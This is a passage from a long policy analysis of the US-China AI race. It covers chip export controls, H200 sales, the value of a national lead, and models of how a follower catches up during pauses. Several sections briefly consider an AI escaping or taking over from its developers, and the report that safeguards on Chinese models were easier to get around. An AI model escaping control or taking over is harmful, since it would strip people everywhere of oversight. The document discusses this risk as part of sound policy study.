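Rhodium Group estimates that the American advantage in 2027 would be sixfold or sevenfold without the stricter policy, so strict enforcement would roughly double it. The Institute for Progress's estimates are consistent with this. If rented and smuggled chips make up about 44 percent of China's supply, losing them all would leave 56 percent, and a sixfold American advantage would become nearly elevenfold. Withdrawing the H200 licences could account for the rest of the increase.

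Chinese companies' statements in late 2026 also suggest that the controls work in the short run. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, said the new rule would slow the training of its models. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said his company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. Smaller developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have no other large businesses to support them and are the last to get the best Chinese chips. The big companies have stockpiles of Nvidia chips, so the full effect may take a year or more to appear.

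China's models were only six or seven months behind in November 2026, although its chips are three to four years behind. This is weak evidence that chips matter little, because China trained many of those models on American chips. The lag in 2027 and 2028 will be a better test, now that renting chips is harder. If strict enforcement doubles the computing gap and the lag stays at six months, Anthropic's argument will be much weaker.

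The evidence so far supports the short-run half of the bet, but only for computing power. If AI automates AI research in 2028, denying chips now probably makes an American lead more likely and somewhat longer. But it may not determine who leads, because the United States would probably be ahead anyway.

### Did the controls speed China up?

China's effort began before the controls. In 2014 the government published a national plan to lead the world in every part of the chip industry by 2030 and started a $26.1 billion investment fund. Anthropic points to this history when it says there is little evidence that the controls will help China catch up. But the controls could still have made the effort bigger or faster.

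Export controls probably made China's effort to build its own chips bigger. Sehgal and Harrison report that the fund grew to more than $143 billion after the controls of 2022, and that chip experts returned to China from abroad. A report covered in Hale's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (September 2026) found that Chinese companies had benefited from the restrictions. The response to the new rule on renting is more direct evidence. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) on Nvidia in 2027, and is considering moving up to half of that to Chinese suppliers, according to Reuters reporting in Freedom Bunker's *China’s Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026). Alibaba is shifting money to its own chip unit, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, plans to spend more on its own designs. These changes give Huawei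 and its rivals customers who would otherwise have preferred Nvidia.

However, more customers won't quickly lead to more chips, because SMIC already sells everything it can make and is limited in how fast it can expand. Chinese cloud companies are also likely to slow their total investment in AI, because they can't get enough domestic chips to replace the American ones. Over the next few years, the controls seem to raise spending on Chinese chips more than they raise the supply.

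Controls on chips and controls on machines also have opposite effects on China's chip industry. A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei a protected market, whereas a ban on lithography machines makes it harder for SMIC to serve that market. Fouquet argues that a ban on machines would eventually create a Chinese equivalent of ASML, but Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment's record since 2023 suggests that this would take a very long time. The AI Futures Project expects strict controls on both to delay Chinese independence by several years, while Huang's side expects controls to hasten it. If the AI Futures Project is right, strict controls help the United States if transformative AI arrives at any time before the late 2030s.

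Sehgal and Harrison report that China supplied 15 percent of its own chips in 2019 and 25 percent in 2025. But these figures cover chips of every kind, and two points can't show whether growth sped up after 2022. They also say that SMIC had reached viable yields on a 5-nanometre process by November 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the later estimate of a 26 percent yield on its easier 7-nanometre process. If SMIC progressed more slowly than they thought, the controls had done less to hasten its progress.

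### What happened when Washington allowed sales

The H200 licences test the claim that selling chips keeps China dependent. The US government approved the sales, but the Chinese government limited the imports. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that by early November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter mainland China. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

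Chinese companies wanted more H200s. By the end of October, a server with eight of them cost over 6 million yuan, or about $900,000, on the unofficial market, roughly three times the price a year earlier. But officials wanted companies to reserve H200s for training models and to use Chinese chips for running them. DeepSeek has since published the software it uses to run one of its models on Huawei's chips. Chinese regulators have also told new state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips, according to the Reuters report that Heffernan cites.

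The Chinese government pursued self-sufficiency even when American chips were on offer, which counts against the industry's argument. The 2022 controls may still have influenced that choice, because Chinese officials may distrust American supplies after Washington cut them off before. If so, the controls did strengthen China's resolve, but relaxing them now would do little to weaken it. An analyst therefore has to judge the next policy change by the effects it would have rather than by whether the first controls were wise.

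Nvidia stopped shipping H200s and other licensed chips of that generation to China in November 2026, without giving a reason. It had sold China $2.4 billion of them in the previous quarter. The American industry still has part of the Chinese market. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia product, worth over $35 billion at list price. While chips are scarce, Nvidia can also sell elsewhere much of what it doesn't sell to China. The loss would be more serious in the 2030s if supply had caught up with demand and Huawei were competing for customers outside China.

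China has also threatened to retaliate. After the November rule, its Commerce Ministry spoke of countermeasures, and China's suspension of a ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire that month (NDTV, *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*). Any American policy that depends on strict controls lasting into the 2030s has to withstand such pressure, as well as changes of president. The White House adviser Kevin Hassett has said the government will tighten controls if it confirms that some of the most advanced chips have reached China. Chinese analysts quoted in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times expect tighter controls to limit access to computing power but also to speed up the shift to domestic chips (Tao 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*).

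### When the costs would outweigh the gains

Rhodium Group's figures suggest that the industry's argument for loose controls holds only if transformative AI arrives after 2030. That is true even if Huang is completely right that Chinese chip output would grow quickly under strict controls and slowly under loose ones. In that case, the United States would have 12 times China's computing power in 2027 under strict controls, compared with seven times under loose ones. By 2030, it would have five times China's computing power under either policy.

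After 2030, strict controls might leave China with a large chip industry of its own, while loose controls might keep it dependent on American computing that the US government could cut off. Supporters of loose controls can therefore argue for selling access now and withdrawing it when AI becomes dangerous or decisive. This plan would work better with rented computing than with chips already in Chinese data centres. It also requires the government to recognise the right moment and act quickly, and Chinese companies would keep every model they had trained by then.

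If Chinese chip output grows quickly whatever Washington does, the United States would have five times China's computing power in 2030 under strict controls and three times under loose ones. If each country concentrated its chips as in the AI Futures Project's scenario, the largest American project would be ahead of the largest Chinese one with a fivefold national advantage, but about equal to it with a threefold one. The AI Futures Project also thinks poor enforcement could reduce the American lead to nearly nothing by 2030, and good enforcement could preserve a strong lead to 2035 and beyond.

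### Could chip policy matter little at any date?

A writer on AI policy argued in a 2025 forum post that both sides of the bet were mistaken. If AI takes off before 2028, new factories will come too late to change who has the chips. If progress is gradual, AI will spread everywhere long before slightly faster growth gives any country a decisive advantage, so adoption matters more than ownership. The post compared chips to capital, which flows to wherever it earns the most. Export controls raise the price of getting chips into China but can't keep them out, and companies can rent computing power from abroad.

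Specialists in chip policy objected that the post had left out the years in between. Restrictions on chips sold in 2025 could affect Chinese models by 2027, and restrictions on chipmaking machines could affect them by about 2030. The specialists also argued that renting computing was a poor substitute for owning chips because the United States could cut it off. The November 2026 rule has since proved them right about this.

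The writer then gave up much of the argument. He accepted that chip controls probably matter even if policies to build factories don't, and that chips, unlike oil, aren't interchangeable, because buyers fear hidden backdoors. He also accepted that who holds the technical lead matters a lot if takeoff is two to six years away. He still thought that restrictions on machines would come too late to affect AI that arrives by 2030, and that Chinese investment would lead to far more production than the West's if takeoff came after 2035.

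His forecast for after 2035 is plausible but far from certain. One of his critics cited an industry forecast that China would spend $38 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2025, a little over half the roughly $70 billion that its main rivals, the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, would spend combined. China also had worse machines. To far outproduce its rivals, it would have to spend much more or learn to build the machines it can't yet buy. It would have more time to do both if AI arrived in 2045 than if it arrived in 2035.

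## What a national lead is worth on short and long horizons

Chip controls are justified only if the lead they protect is worth having. People who want the United States to stay ahead expect its lead to bring military dominance, bargaining power, influence over the rules for AI, or time to develop AI carefully. Each of these benefits requires a lead of a different length, and some are easier to get if transformative AI arrives soon.

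### What a lead could buy

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, describes how AI could provide one in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He gives the example of the 1991 Gulf War, in which Iraq had at least as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost over 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because AI would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade.

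If progress runs at ten times its normal speed, a lead of two or three years is worth 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress. But a lead of seven months, roughly what the United States had in late 2026, is worth only about six years. For seven months to equal the Gulf War gap of 20 to 30 years, progress would have to run 34 to 51 times faster than normal, fitting a century of ordinary progress into two or three years. Aschenbrenner thinks this sort of speed is possible, and writes that in a fast takeoff a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from AI far beyond it.

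The coalition also had its better weapons in the field, whereas an AI lead at first gives a country only better designs, which it must turn into weapons before its rival catches up. Hacking is the main exception, since it needs no new factories, and Aschenbrenner suggests that superhuman hacking could shut down an enemy's armed forces. Software is therefore more likely than new drones or missiles to make a short lead decisive.

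Aschenbrenner envisions the United States using a lead of about two years to bargain with China. Once the United States is clearly going to win, it would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology. The lead has to be long enough to convince Chinese leaders that they have lost, without frightening them into attacking first. They would also have to trust an American promise that nobody could enforce.

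A country may need only a small technical lead to influence the rules for AI. Anthropic argues that the countries that lead in developing and deploying AI can shape the norms that govern it. Deployment matters because foreign companies and governments tend to adopt the standards of the systems they already use. This influence takes years to build, so it is worth more if AI spreads gradually before it becomes transformative.

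A lead can also provide time to be careful. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to be able to "cash in" part of its lead, for example by delaying for six months in the middle of takeoff to make AI safer. He thinks a two-year lead would allow this and a two-month lead would leave no margin. On paper, a seven-month lead is just enough for a six-month delay. But seven months is less than half of the 1.3-year pause that came out best in many of Bostrom's calculations, and a leader that halts completely may be caught sooner than its measured lead suggests.

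When a country delays to be cautious, it gives up that much of its lead. If the United States had a two-year lead, it could delay for six months and still be 18 months ahead when it offered China a deal. If its lead were seven months, the same delay would leave it only one month ahead, so it would have to choose between caution and dominance.

The arrival date affects the value of a lead mainly through the speed of takeoff. Forethought expects a slower takeoff if AI arrives late, which would make a seven-month lead less valuable militarily than it would be in 2027. But that forecast is partly based on taking a late date as evidence that AI is hard to improve, so hurrying AI along wouldn't necessarily make a government's lead more valuable.

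### The case for near-term leads

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, applied this reasoning to chip policy in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. He argued that if China couldn't get that many, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. Since AI can help build better AI, they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. If China could get the chips, it and the United States would both have the technology. China might then pull ahead by putting more talent and money into military uses, helped by its large industrial base.

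Amodei presents the lasting advantage only as a possibility. A head start alone would not produce it, since the follower may stay the same number of months behind. During takeoff that delay means a growing gap in ability, but the gap closes once the leader's progress slows. To stay ahead for good, the leader would have to use the period when its advantage is greatest to hold its rival back or gain a permanent edge in resources.

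The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment* describes Anthropic's latest paper as treating that competition as make-or-break for the United States. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese technology, disputes the idea that a couple of years will settle it. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026), he asks why Amodei's date of 2026 or 2027 has become 2028 in the paper. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* reports that in January 2026 Amodei thought transformative AI could be two years away, about the same as his estimate a year earlier.

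A forecast that slips by a year may still be nearly right. But a government that always plans for the next two years will keep choosing policies with early benefits and later drawbacks. If transformative AI doesn't arrive until 2040, that government will have faced those drawbacks many times.

### A lead can be safe and still be short

The commenter who asked for a baseline in 2023 thought China mattered less if AI was close. That argument still holds for the next year or two. If the United States will very probably be ahead in both 2028 and 2029, getting AI in 2028 rather than 2029 has little effect on who leads.

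This is compatible with Aschenbrenner's claim that near-term leads are the most important. His claim is about V, how much better an American lead is than a Chinese one, while the commenter's is about Δp, how much a shift in AI's arrival date raises the chance that the United States leads. The value of the shift through its effect on who leads is about Δp × V. As an invented example, suppose V is 100 if AI arrives soon and takes off fast, and 30 if it arrives late and takes off slowly. Suppose also that moving arrival from 2029 to 2028 raises the American chance of leading from 93 to 95 percent, while moving it from 2045 to 2035 raises it from 50 to 70 percent. The near shift is then worth 2 and the distant one 6. So a lead can be worth more than three times as much in the near term and still give a weaker reason to hurry.

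They do disagree about whether the near-term lead is safe. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought China could compete by building larger data centres and stealing American methods. He expected 7-nanometre chips to be good enough and China to make plenty of them within a few years. SMIC's low yields suggest he overestimated China's chip factories.

His worry about theft is harder to dismiss, because spies threaten the near-term lead much more than Chinese research does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe five security levels, of which only the highest can stop the most determined attacks by a well-resourced state. Observers generally put AI companies at level two or three. If Chinese spies copied the best American model, they could wipe out most of the lead in a day, though China would still have fewer chips to run it on.

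The commenter cared about which country is ahead, whereas Aschenbrenner also cares about the size of the lead. By the 2026 measurements, the United States is likely to be first if AI arrives in 2027, but its lead is far short of the two years that Aschenbrenner calls healthy.

Neither view gives the United States a strong reason to make AI arrive even sooner. Aschenbrenner mainly wants better security at AI companies and Amodei wants export controls, both of which would lengthen the lead without requiring AI to come sooner. If American companies go faster while Chinese ones keep copying them, the gap in months may not change. The belief that leads matter most if AI arrives soon is a reason to protect the lead in case it does. It could even be a reason to prefer a later arrival, when less would depend on who is ahead, except that China would then have a better chance of leading.

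### Adoption and industry

Ding's research on earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, puts more weight on how widely a country uses a technology than on who develops it first. He and Allan Dafoe, another AI governance researcher, applied this to armed forces in a 2023 paper. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's summary, Ding and Dafoe think a country is unlikely to turn advances in AI quickly into military dominance. Military strength depends mostly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and robots aren't yet good enough to build them much faster.

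In an economic contest that lasts for decades, a small difference in adoption can outweigh a head start of months, as a rough calculation shows. Aschenbrenner thinks AI could raise economic growth to tens of percent a year. Suppose growth rises from 3 to 30 percent, and the United States gets there seven months before China. By the time China's growth rises too, the American economy has grown about 15 percent relative to China's. If China then uses AI more widely and grows by 35 percent a year, it catches up in under four years. With a two-year lead, the American gain would be 59 percent and China would need about 12 years to catch up.

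The calculation assumes that the leader doesn't use its head start to stop the follower, but Aschenbrenner expects a dominant power to be able to do that. So the argument for adoption is strongest if takeoff is slow or nuclear weapons still protect the follower, and weak if seven months is enough to disarm a rival.

Chan told Congress that the United States would have the decisive advantage if only computing power and the race to AGI mattered. But he thinks China is running several other races, including making models cheaper to run and building AI into machines. Amodei partly agrees, since he expects China's industrial base to matter if both countries have equally good AI. Amodei and Ding differ mainly about how long the United States can keep China from matching its AI.

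According to Forethought, if AI research isn't fully automated until 2045, AI will probably have been part of everyday economic life for years by then. Much of the contest over adoption would be over before transformative AI arrived. Both countries would probably also have far more robots, which removes one obstacle to turning better designs into weapons. A lead of a few months in 2045 could therefore be worth more to the country with the most automated factories, which on present trends would be China, than to its rival.

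Superior technology often fails to win wars. A student of international relations who replied to Aschenbrenner and Amodei pointed to Afghanistan, which the United States left in 2021 despite its enormous advantage in weapons and wealth. Countries fight most wars with limited aims and give up when their losses get too high. AI might let a country win with so few losses that this restraint disappears. Both sides might also use everything they have to win a war over superintelligence. The example shows that an ordinary technical advantage can be worth little, but it doesn't rule out a decisive one.

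### Whether being first is worth the risk

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to AGI is in no country's interest, even the winner's. They accept, for the sake of argument, that AGI may come soon and that controlling it would bring global dominance. They point out that alignment research addresses only one of the dangers. Others include war to prevent a rival from getting AGI, deliberate misuse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI that obeys its owners. Many of the remedies are laws and agreements, which take time to negotiate however good the technology is.

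They also doubt that the winner would become dominant. A country with AI at "level 30" might dominate one at level 15, but perhaps not one at level 29. A rival that is falling behind can steal the leading model, sabotage its developer or bomb the data centre. A very fast takeoff could create a larger gap, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case nobody would have the advantage.

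The table shows the argument as payoffs to one of two countries. The first column shows the situation as supporters of racing see it, the next adds the extra danger of a race, and the last allows for doubts about dominance.

| What the countries do | Supporters' view | With the danger of a race | With doubts about dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 4 | 3 |
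| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even in the last column, a country does at least as well by racing as by holding back, whatever the rival does. It gets 3 either way if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. With these payoffs, holding back is better only if it makes the rival less likely to race, as the two writers believe it does. If racing makes the rival certain to race as well, the country can expect 1 from racing, and holding back is better if it lowers the chance of the rival racing to below two-thirds. The writers use their numbers only to rank the outcomes, so two-thirds is just an illustration. They also mention that human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival. If a race between both countries is worse than losing, holding back is better even against a rival who is certain to race.

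Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reach a similar conclusion, arguing that a country that races might lose the race, start a war or lose control of its AI. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even against superintelligence, but Aschenbrenner expects better sensors to find submarines and swarms of tiny drones to disable missiles. Nobody can test either claim yet. Even if Fearon is right, leaders who fear losing their nuclear forces may be quicker to use them in a crisis.

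Both papers recommend cooperation. The United States and the Soviet Union reached arms control agreements during the Cold War, and the United States even shared information about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share safety methods. Aschenbrenner objects that a treaty on superintelligence would be unstable, because a country that secretly broke it could gain a decisive advantage in months. He argues that the arms agreements of the 1980s were stable because each side kept thousands of warheads and had little to gain by cheating. If he overestimates the value of a few months' lead, cheating is also less tempting and his objection to treaties is weaker.

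Deterrence could be an alternative to a treaty. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues propose that each country threaten to sabotage any rival project that comes close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such threats might slow AI down for a while. But the threats could lead to war, and they depend on targets that a rival can find and damage. That makes deterrence better suited to the next few years, when training needs huge data centres, than to the 2040s, when better methods and chips may let developers do without them.

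The two papers are most persuasive about a deliberate race to dominate the world. They give less guidance on a modest lead that a country doesn't try to widen by taking risks. Such a lead could still give the country time to be cautious, provided rivals don't mistake it for an attempt at domination.

### Would a Chinese lead be worse than an American one?

Aschenbrenner's main fear is that a dictator with superintelligence could stay in power forever. Robot police and soldiers would never refuse orders, so the dictator would face no danger of a coup or a popular uprising. He points to the Chinese government's mass surveillance, its detention of Uyghurs, its suppression of Hong Kong and its threats against Taiwan. He says he favours democracy because he doesn't know which values are right, and democracies can correct their mistakes. Amodei likewise expects China's government to be less restrained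 abroad if it matches the United States in AI.

Rendall and colleagues answer that an American monopoly could also produce a dictator in the United States. Aschenbrenner relies on people being able to vote leaders out and disobey illegal orders, but the same robot soldiers would weaken that safeguard. Rendall and colleagues add that the Trump administration has sought global dominance in AI while showing little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. If so, it might not use an American lead to be careful.

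The safety record doesn't clearly favour either country. Chan reports that CAISI and others found it easier to get around the safeguards on Chinese models. Most leading Chinese models are also open, so nobody can withdraw them if they prove dangerous, though Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for a while. On the other hand, a 2026 forum essay argues that the Chinese Communist Party's fear of losing power gives it a strong reason to stop an AI that escapes control. The Party also seems willing to put other aims ahead of speed, since it has limited imports of American chips and publicised court rulings that protect workers from replacement by AI. But Chinese officials may be afraid to report problems to their superiors, and an employee who warned the public would probably face punishment, whereas American employees can raise the alarm much more openly.

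Someone who prefers an American lead still has to decide how much danger to accept for it. Suppose a future under American leadership is worth 100 and an AI takeover is worth nothing. Hurrying raises the chance of an American lead, if there is no takeover, from 80 to 90 percent, but it also raises the risk of a takeover from 10 to 15 percent. On these invented numbers, hurrying is worthwhile only if a future under Chinese leadership is worth less than about 47. It therefore makes sense for someone who thinks Chinese leadership would be almost as bad as a takeover, but not for someone who thinks it would be only somewhat worse than American leadership.

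The case for an American lead over a Chinese one also depends on when AI arrives. If it arrives before January 2029, the Trump administration will be in office. If it arrives at the end of 2045, Americans will have held five more presidential elections, and Xi Jinping would be 92. Judgements about particular leaders are therefore much less relevant to an arrival in 2045 than to one in 2027. For the later date, the case depends on whether American institutions are likely to stay freer than China's over two decades. That seems more likely than not, but the range of possible governments in both countries is much wider by then.

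404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* says an American AI dystopia would be preferable to a Chinese one, but objects that there are other choices. Comparing only the two possible winners leaves out an agreement in which neither country can dominate, which might be better than either monopoly.

### The view from Beijing

A Chinese government that fears American domination would see most of the strategic arguments for earlier AI as arguments against it. Bringing AI forward from 2045 to 2035 would raise the United States' chance of leading, and much of that increase would come from a fall in China's chance. A shift from 2029 to 2028 would matter less, since China would probably be behind in either year. In the near term, Beijing has more reason to care about the length of the American lead than about the arrival date. A seven-month lead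 might be tolerable, but a two-year lead could force China to accept American terms.

Beijing would also rank Amodei's two possible worlds in the opposite order. It most wants to prevent the one in which only the United States and its allies have powerful AI, and its best outcome may be the parity that he fears. China's efforts to make its own chips are consistent with this view, but also with Chan's simpler explanation that Chinese policymakers care more about using AI than about reaching AGI. Rendall and colleagues, too, see no clear sign that China is racing to superintelligence. A government that doesn't expect AGI soon has less reason to fear its early arrival and little reason to give up much to delay it.

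Other parts of the calculation have the same sign for both countries. A Chinese patient gains as much as an American one from an earlier cure, if it is available in China. Amodei says he wants authoritarian countries to share in the scientific and medical benefits and to be denied only military dominance. An AI takeover would be as bad for China as for the United States. More time for safety research could help both, whoever is ahead.

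A pause is awkward to negotiate, even if both governments want one for safety reasons. A long pause would give China time to build chip factories, so American officials may suspect that a Chinese proposal is an attempt to catch up. Chinese officials may suspect that the United States is proposing a pause to preserve its lead, especially if chip controls stay in place. The suspicion should be weaker for a pause of a few months, which is too short to build a chip industry.

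### What other countries gain or lose

An American lead doesn't guarantee that America's friends will share in it. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The department cited unspecified national security concerns. The order covered citizens of allied countries as well as Chinese citizens. A French or Japanese official who had counted on American leadership could reasonably worry about access to more powerful systems.

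Chinese open models offer some protection, because a company that has downloaded one can keep using it whatever the US or Chinese government decides. Chan says developers from Japan to Africa are building on models from Alibaba and DeepSeek. While the US and China compete for customers, other countries can get good AI cheaply and play one supplier off against the other. They would lose these advantages if either country became dominant, and would lose some of them if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models.

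The countries that supply the chip industry have the most influence if AI arrives soon. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan control machines, memory and factories that neither the United States nor China can yet replace. By 2045 China may have its own versions, and American chipmakers may have more factories at home. An early arrival is also dangerous for Taiwan. Aschenbrenner notes that some AGI forecasts fall close to the date by which observers think China could be ready to invade. Taiwan's factories give the United States a reason to defend the island, but also give both countries more to fight over.

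Countries outside the contest may want a small gap between the leaders, so that neither can dictate to them. But a small gap leaves the leader little time for caution, and people everywhere would suffer if it lost control of its AI. The best outcome for these countries may be a narrow lead and an agreement that keeps both superpowers from racing. They would have more time to help negotiate that agreement if transformative AI arrived in 2045, but the suppliers among them could put more pressure on both sides if it arrived in 2027.

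## How rivals respond when the leader speeds up or slows down

When one country speeds up or slows down its AI development, its rival's pace changes too. Forecasts of who would lead at two different dates often leave this out and treat each country's progress as fixed. Chinese companies learn from American models, so faster American progress gives them more to copy, and an American halt would gradually leave them with nothing new. Chinese leaders might also spend more if they thought the United States was pulling away, or agree to slow down if the United States did. American companies respond to one another in much the same ways.

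### A follower that copies

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower separated by a capability gap, G. The follower advances through its own research at a speed a, and through knowledge diffusion, which closes a share d of the gap each month, so its total speed is a + dG. The further behind it is, the more it gains from diffusion, and it gains nothing once it draws level.

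If the leader halts, the follower draws level after

ln(1 + dG/a)/d months.

If the follower was keeping pace before the leader halted, the raw lead is G/(a + dG) months. The follower takes longer than that to catch up because it slows down as it has less left to copy.

Gan's main case assumes a raw lead of six months and a catch-up time of 12, so the leader could halt for a year before losing its lead. He takes both figures from the AI Futures Project, which put the raw lead at four to eight months, and uses his model to work out how much copying they imply. If research speeds are constant, the follower must get about 80 percent of its progress from the leader. During a halt, it would then close 69 percent of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six. With a raw lead of four months, the follower would have to get 94 percent of its progress from the leader, and with eight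 months, 58 percent.

A follower that relies more on its own research catches up sooner. Each follower in the next table starts six months behind. The last column shows how long the follower would need to catch up if both countries had paused for 24 months and it then secretly resumed. A mutual pause leaves the gap unchanged, but computing power keeps growing, so a country that cheats later can do its research faster.

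| Computing power behind the follower's own research, relative to the leader's | Catch-up time at the start | Catch-up time after a 24-month mutual pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (Gan's main case) | 12.0 months | 5.7 months |
| about 7.5% | 9.1 months | 3.6 months |
| about 18% | 7.6 months | 2.6 months |
| 50% | 6.0 months | 1.7 months |
| 100% | 4.4 months | 1.2 months |

China probably has much more computing power than the follower in Gan's main case. In Rhodium Group's looser-policy scenario, the United States has seven times China's computing power in 2027. By interpolation, a follower with a seventh of the leader's computing power would catch up in about eight months. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the largest Chinese project has half as many chips as the largest American one, and it would need only six months to catch up. A 12-month halt is therefore plausible only if Chinese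 companies get very little from their own research.

These preprints are by one economist, who calibrated the models to the AI Futures Project's judgements rather than to measurements. The direction of the results is therefore more reliable than their size.

### The same lead at a later date

By the 2040s China might make as many advanced chips as the United States. A six-month American lead would then allow a halt of only 4.4 months, because China would have more computing power than the United States had when it made the same progress. So even if the United States were still six months ahead in 2045, it would have less time to be careful than the same lead might give it in 2027.

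Slower growth in computing power would help. If the stock of chips were by then doubling every four years instead of every six months, by Gan's formula an equal follower would take 5.8 months to catch up. After a 24-month mutual pause, it would take 4.9 months, compared with 1.2 months if chips kept doubling every six months. The time to respond to cheating might therefore be short at the start of a late pause, but shrink slowly.

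### Does speeding up preserve a lead?

If the leader moves at a steady speed v, the gap settles at (v − a)/d, the distance at which copying exactly makes up the difference between the leader's speed and the follower's own research speed, a. If v is less than a, the follower eventually overtakes the leader, unless the leader finishes first.

Dividing the gap by v gives the raw lead in months, (1 − a/v)/d, which can't exceed 1/d however fast the leader goes. The next table shows where each measure eventually settles if the leader changes speed and the follower's own research continues at the same pace. It uses the constant-speed version of Gan's main case, in which 1/d is about 7.6 months.

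| Leader's speed | Capability gap, compared with now | Raw lead | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.4 times | 4.5 months | 6.8 months |
| Unchanged | 1 | 6.0 months | 12.0 months |
| Double | 2.3 times | 6.8 months | 17.2 months |

Doubling the leader's speed therefore more than doubles the capability gap but adds less than a month to the raw lead. The wider gap would help someone who wants a military advantage during takeoff. Rivals would also take longer to catch up, which would help someone who wants time for caution, but only if the leader later stopped to use it. If the United States doubled its speed for a year, it would bring later milestones forward by a year and could then halt for about four and a half months longer before rivals caught up. Counting only time to prepare, that is worthwhile if a month of the halt is worth more than about 2.7 of the months lost.

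The gain also depends on the follower not reacting. Gan assumes that the follower keeps to a fixed programme, but his formula also gives the effect of a reaction. If China doubled its own research when the United States doubled its speed, the raw lead would return to six months and the catch-up time to 12 months. Both countries would advance twice as fast and have less time to prepare. If American talk of a race led China to double its research while American companies went no faster, the raw lead would fall to 4.5 months.

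China's ability to react depends on the date. In 2027 it could raise its budgets but couldn't buy or make enough chips to match a large American push. It might put more effort into copying and spying instead, which would raise d. By the 2040s it might be able to match such a push with its own chips. The risk of provoking China is therefore a stronger objection to speeding up AI when the baseline date is distant, even though an earlier date would also improve the odds of an American lead.

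The source of the extra speed also matters. A new method that anyone can learn from a published paper or a released model helps the follower almost at once. More chips, or a method that stays secret, can widen the gap. RAND modeled when economic feedback turns a temporary lead into a lasting one. For example, a leader might earn more from AI and spend the money on further research, so that v keeps rising relative to a. RAND warns that governments may overreact to a passing lead or underestimate an early advantage that will last.

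Gan also estimates the effects of better security and chip controls, which lengthen a lead without making AI arrive sooner. If security halves the rate of diffusion, the catch-up time rises from 12 to 14.9 months. If chip controls slow the follower's own research by a quarter, it rises from 12 to 13.5 months.

### Slowing down alone or together

In Gan's main scenario, a full-speed race between the two countries carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. If the leader pauses alone for 12 months and uses the time for safety research, the chance falls to 29 percent. It is only slightly lower, at 27 percent, if both countries pause for 12 months. But a mutual pause can last longer because neither country overtakes the other, and a 24-month mutual pause lowers the chance to 7 percent.

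Some ways of slowing down unilaterally raise the global risk of catastrophe. In Gan's model, if the leader keeps its own monthly risk below a ceiling and the follower is ignored, the chance that the leader's AI causes a catastrophe falls from 75 to 65 percent. When the follower is included and races, the global chance rises from 80 to 97 percent. The ceiling slows the leader mostly near the end of takeoff, which gives the follower time to reach the same dangerous level with less safety knowledge. If the leader instead spends a steady 5 percent of its computing power on research and 25 percent on safety throughout, the global chance falls to 41 percent.

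All these figures assume that the first country to finish takeoff ends the danger from the other, perhaps by using its AI for defence. If the follower's danger continues until it also finishes, the leader's 12-month pause lowers the chance only from 99 to 94 percent, and a 24-month mutual pause leaves it at 79 percent. The follower's safety research then matters a great deal, which is a reason to share safety methods even with a rival.

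A mutual pause can fail if a country expects to gain by cheating. Gan assigns each country a value of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly resumes gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond in time, and 1.0 if the rival finds out and restarts. Cheating therefore has no expected benefit if the chance of discovery is at least 32 percent, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

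Inspectors have to detect cheating before the cheater catches up. As the catch-up time shrinks during the pause, they must look harder, which costs more. After 18.9 months in Gan's example, the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months and inspections cost more than either country gains from the agreement. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement can last 31.8 months, and if they cost twice as much, it can't begin. It lasts 25.5 months if both countries also commit to the same safety research and let inspectors check it. AI Futures' Plan A proposes a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040.

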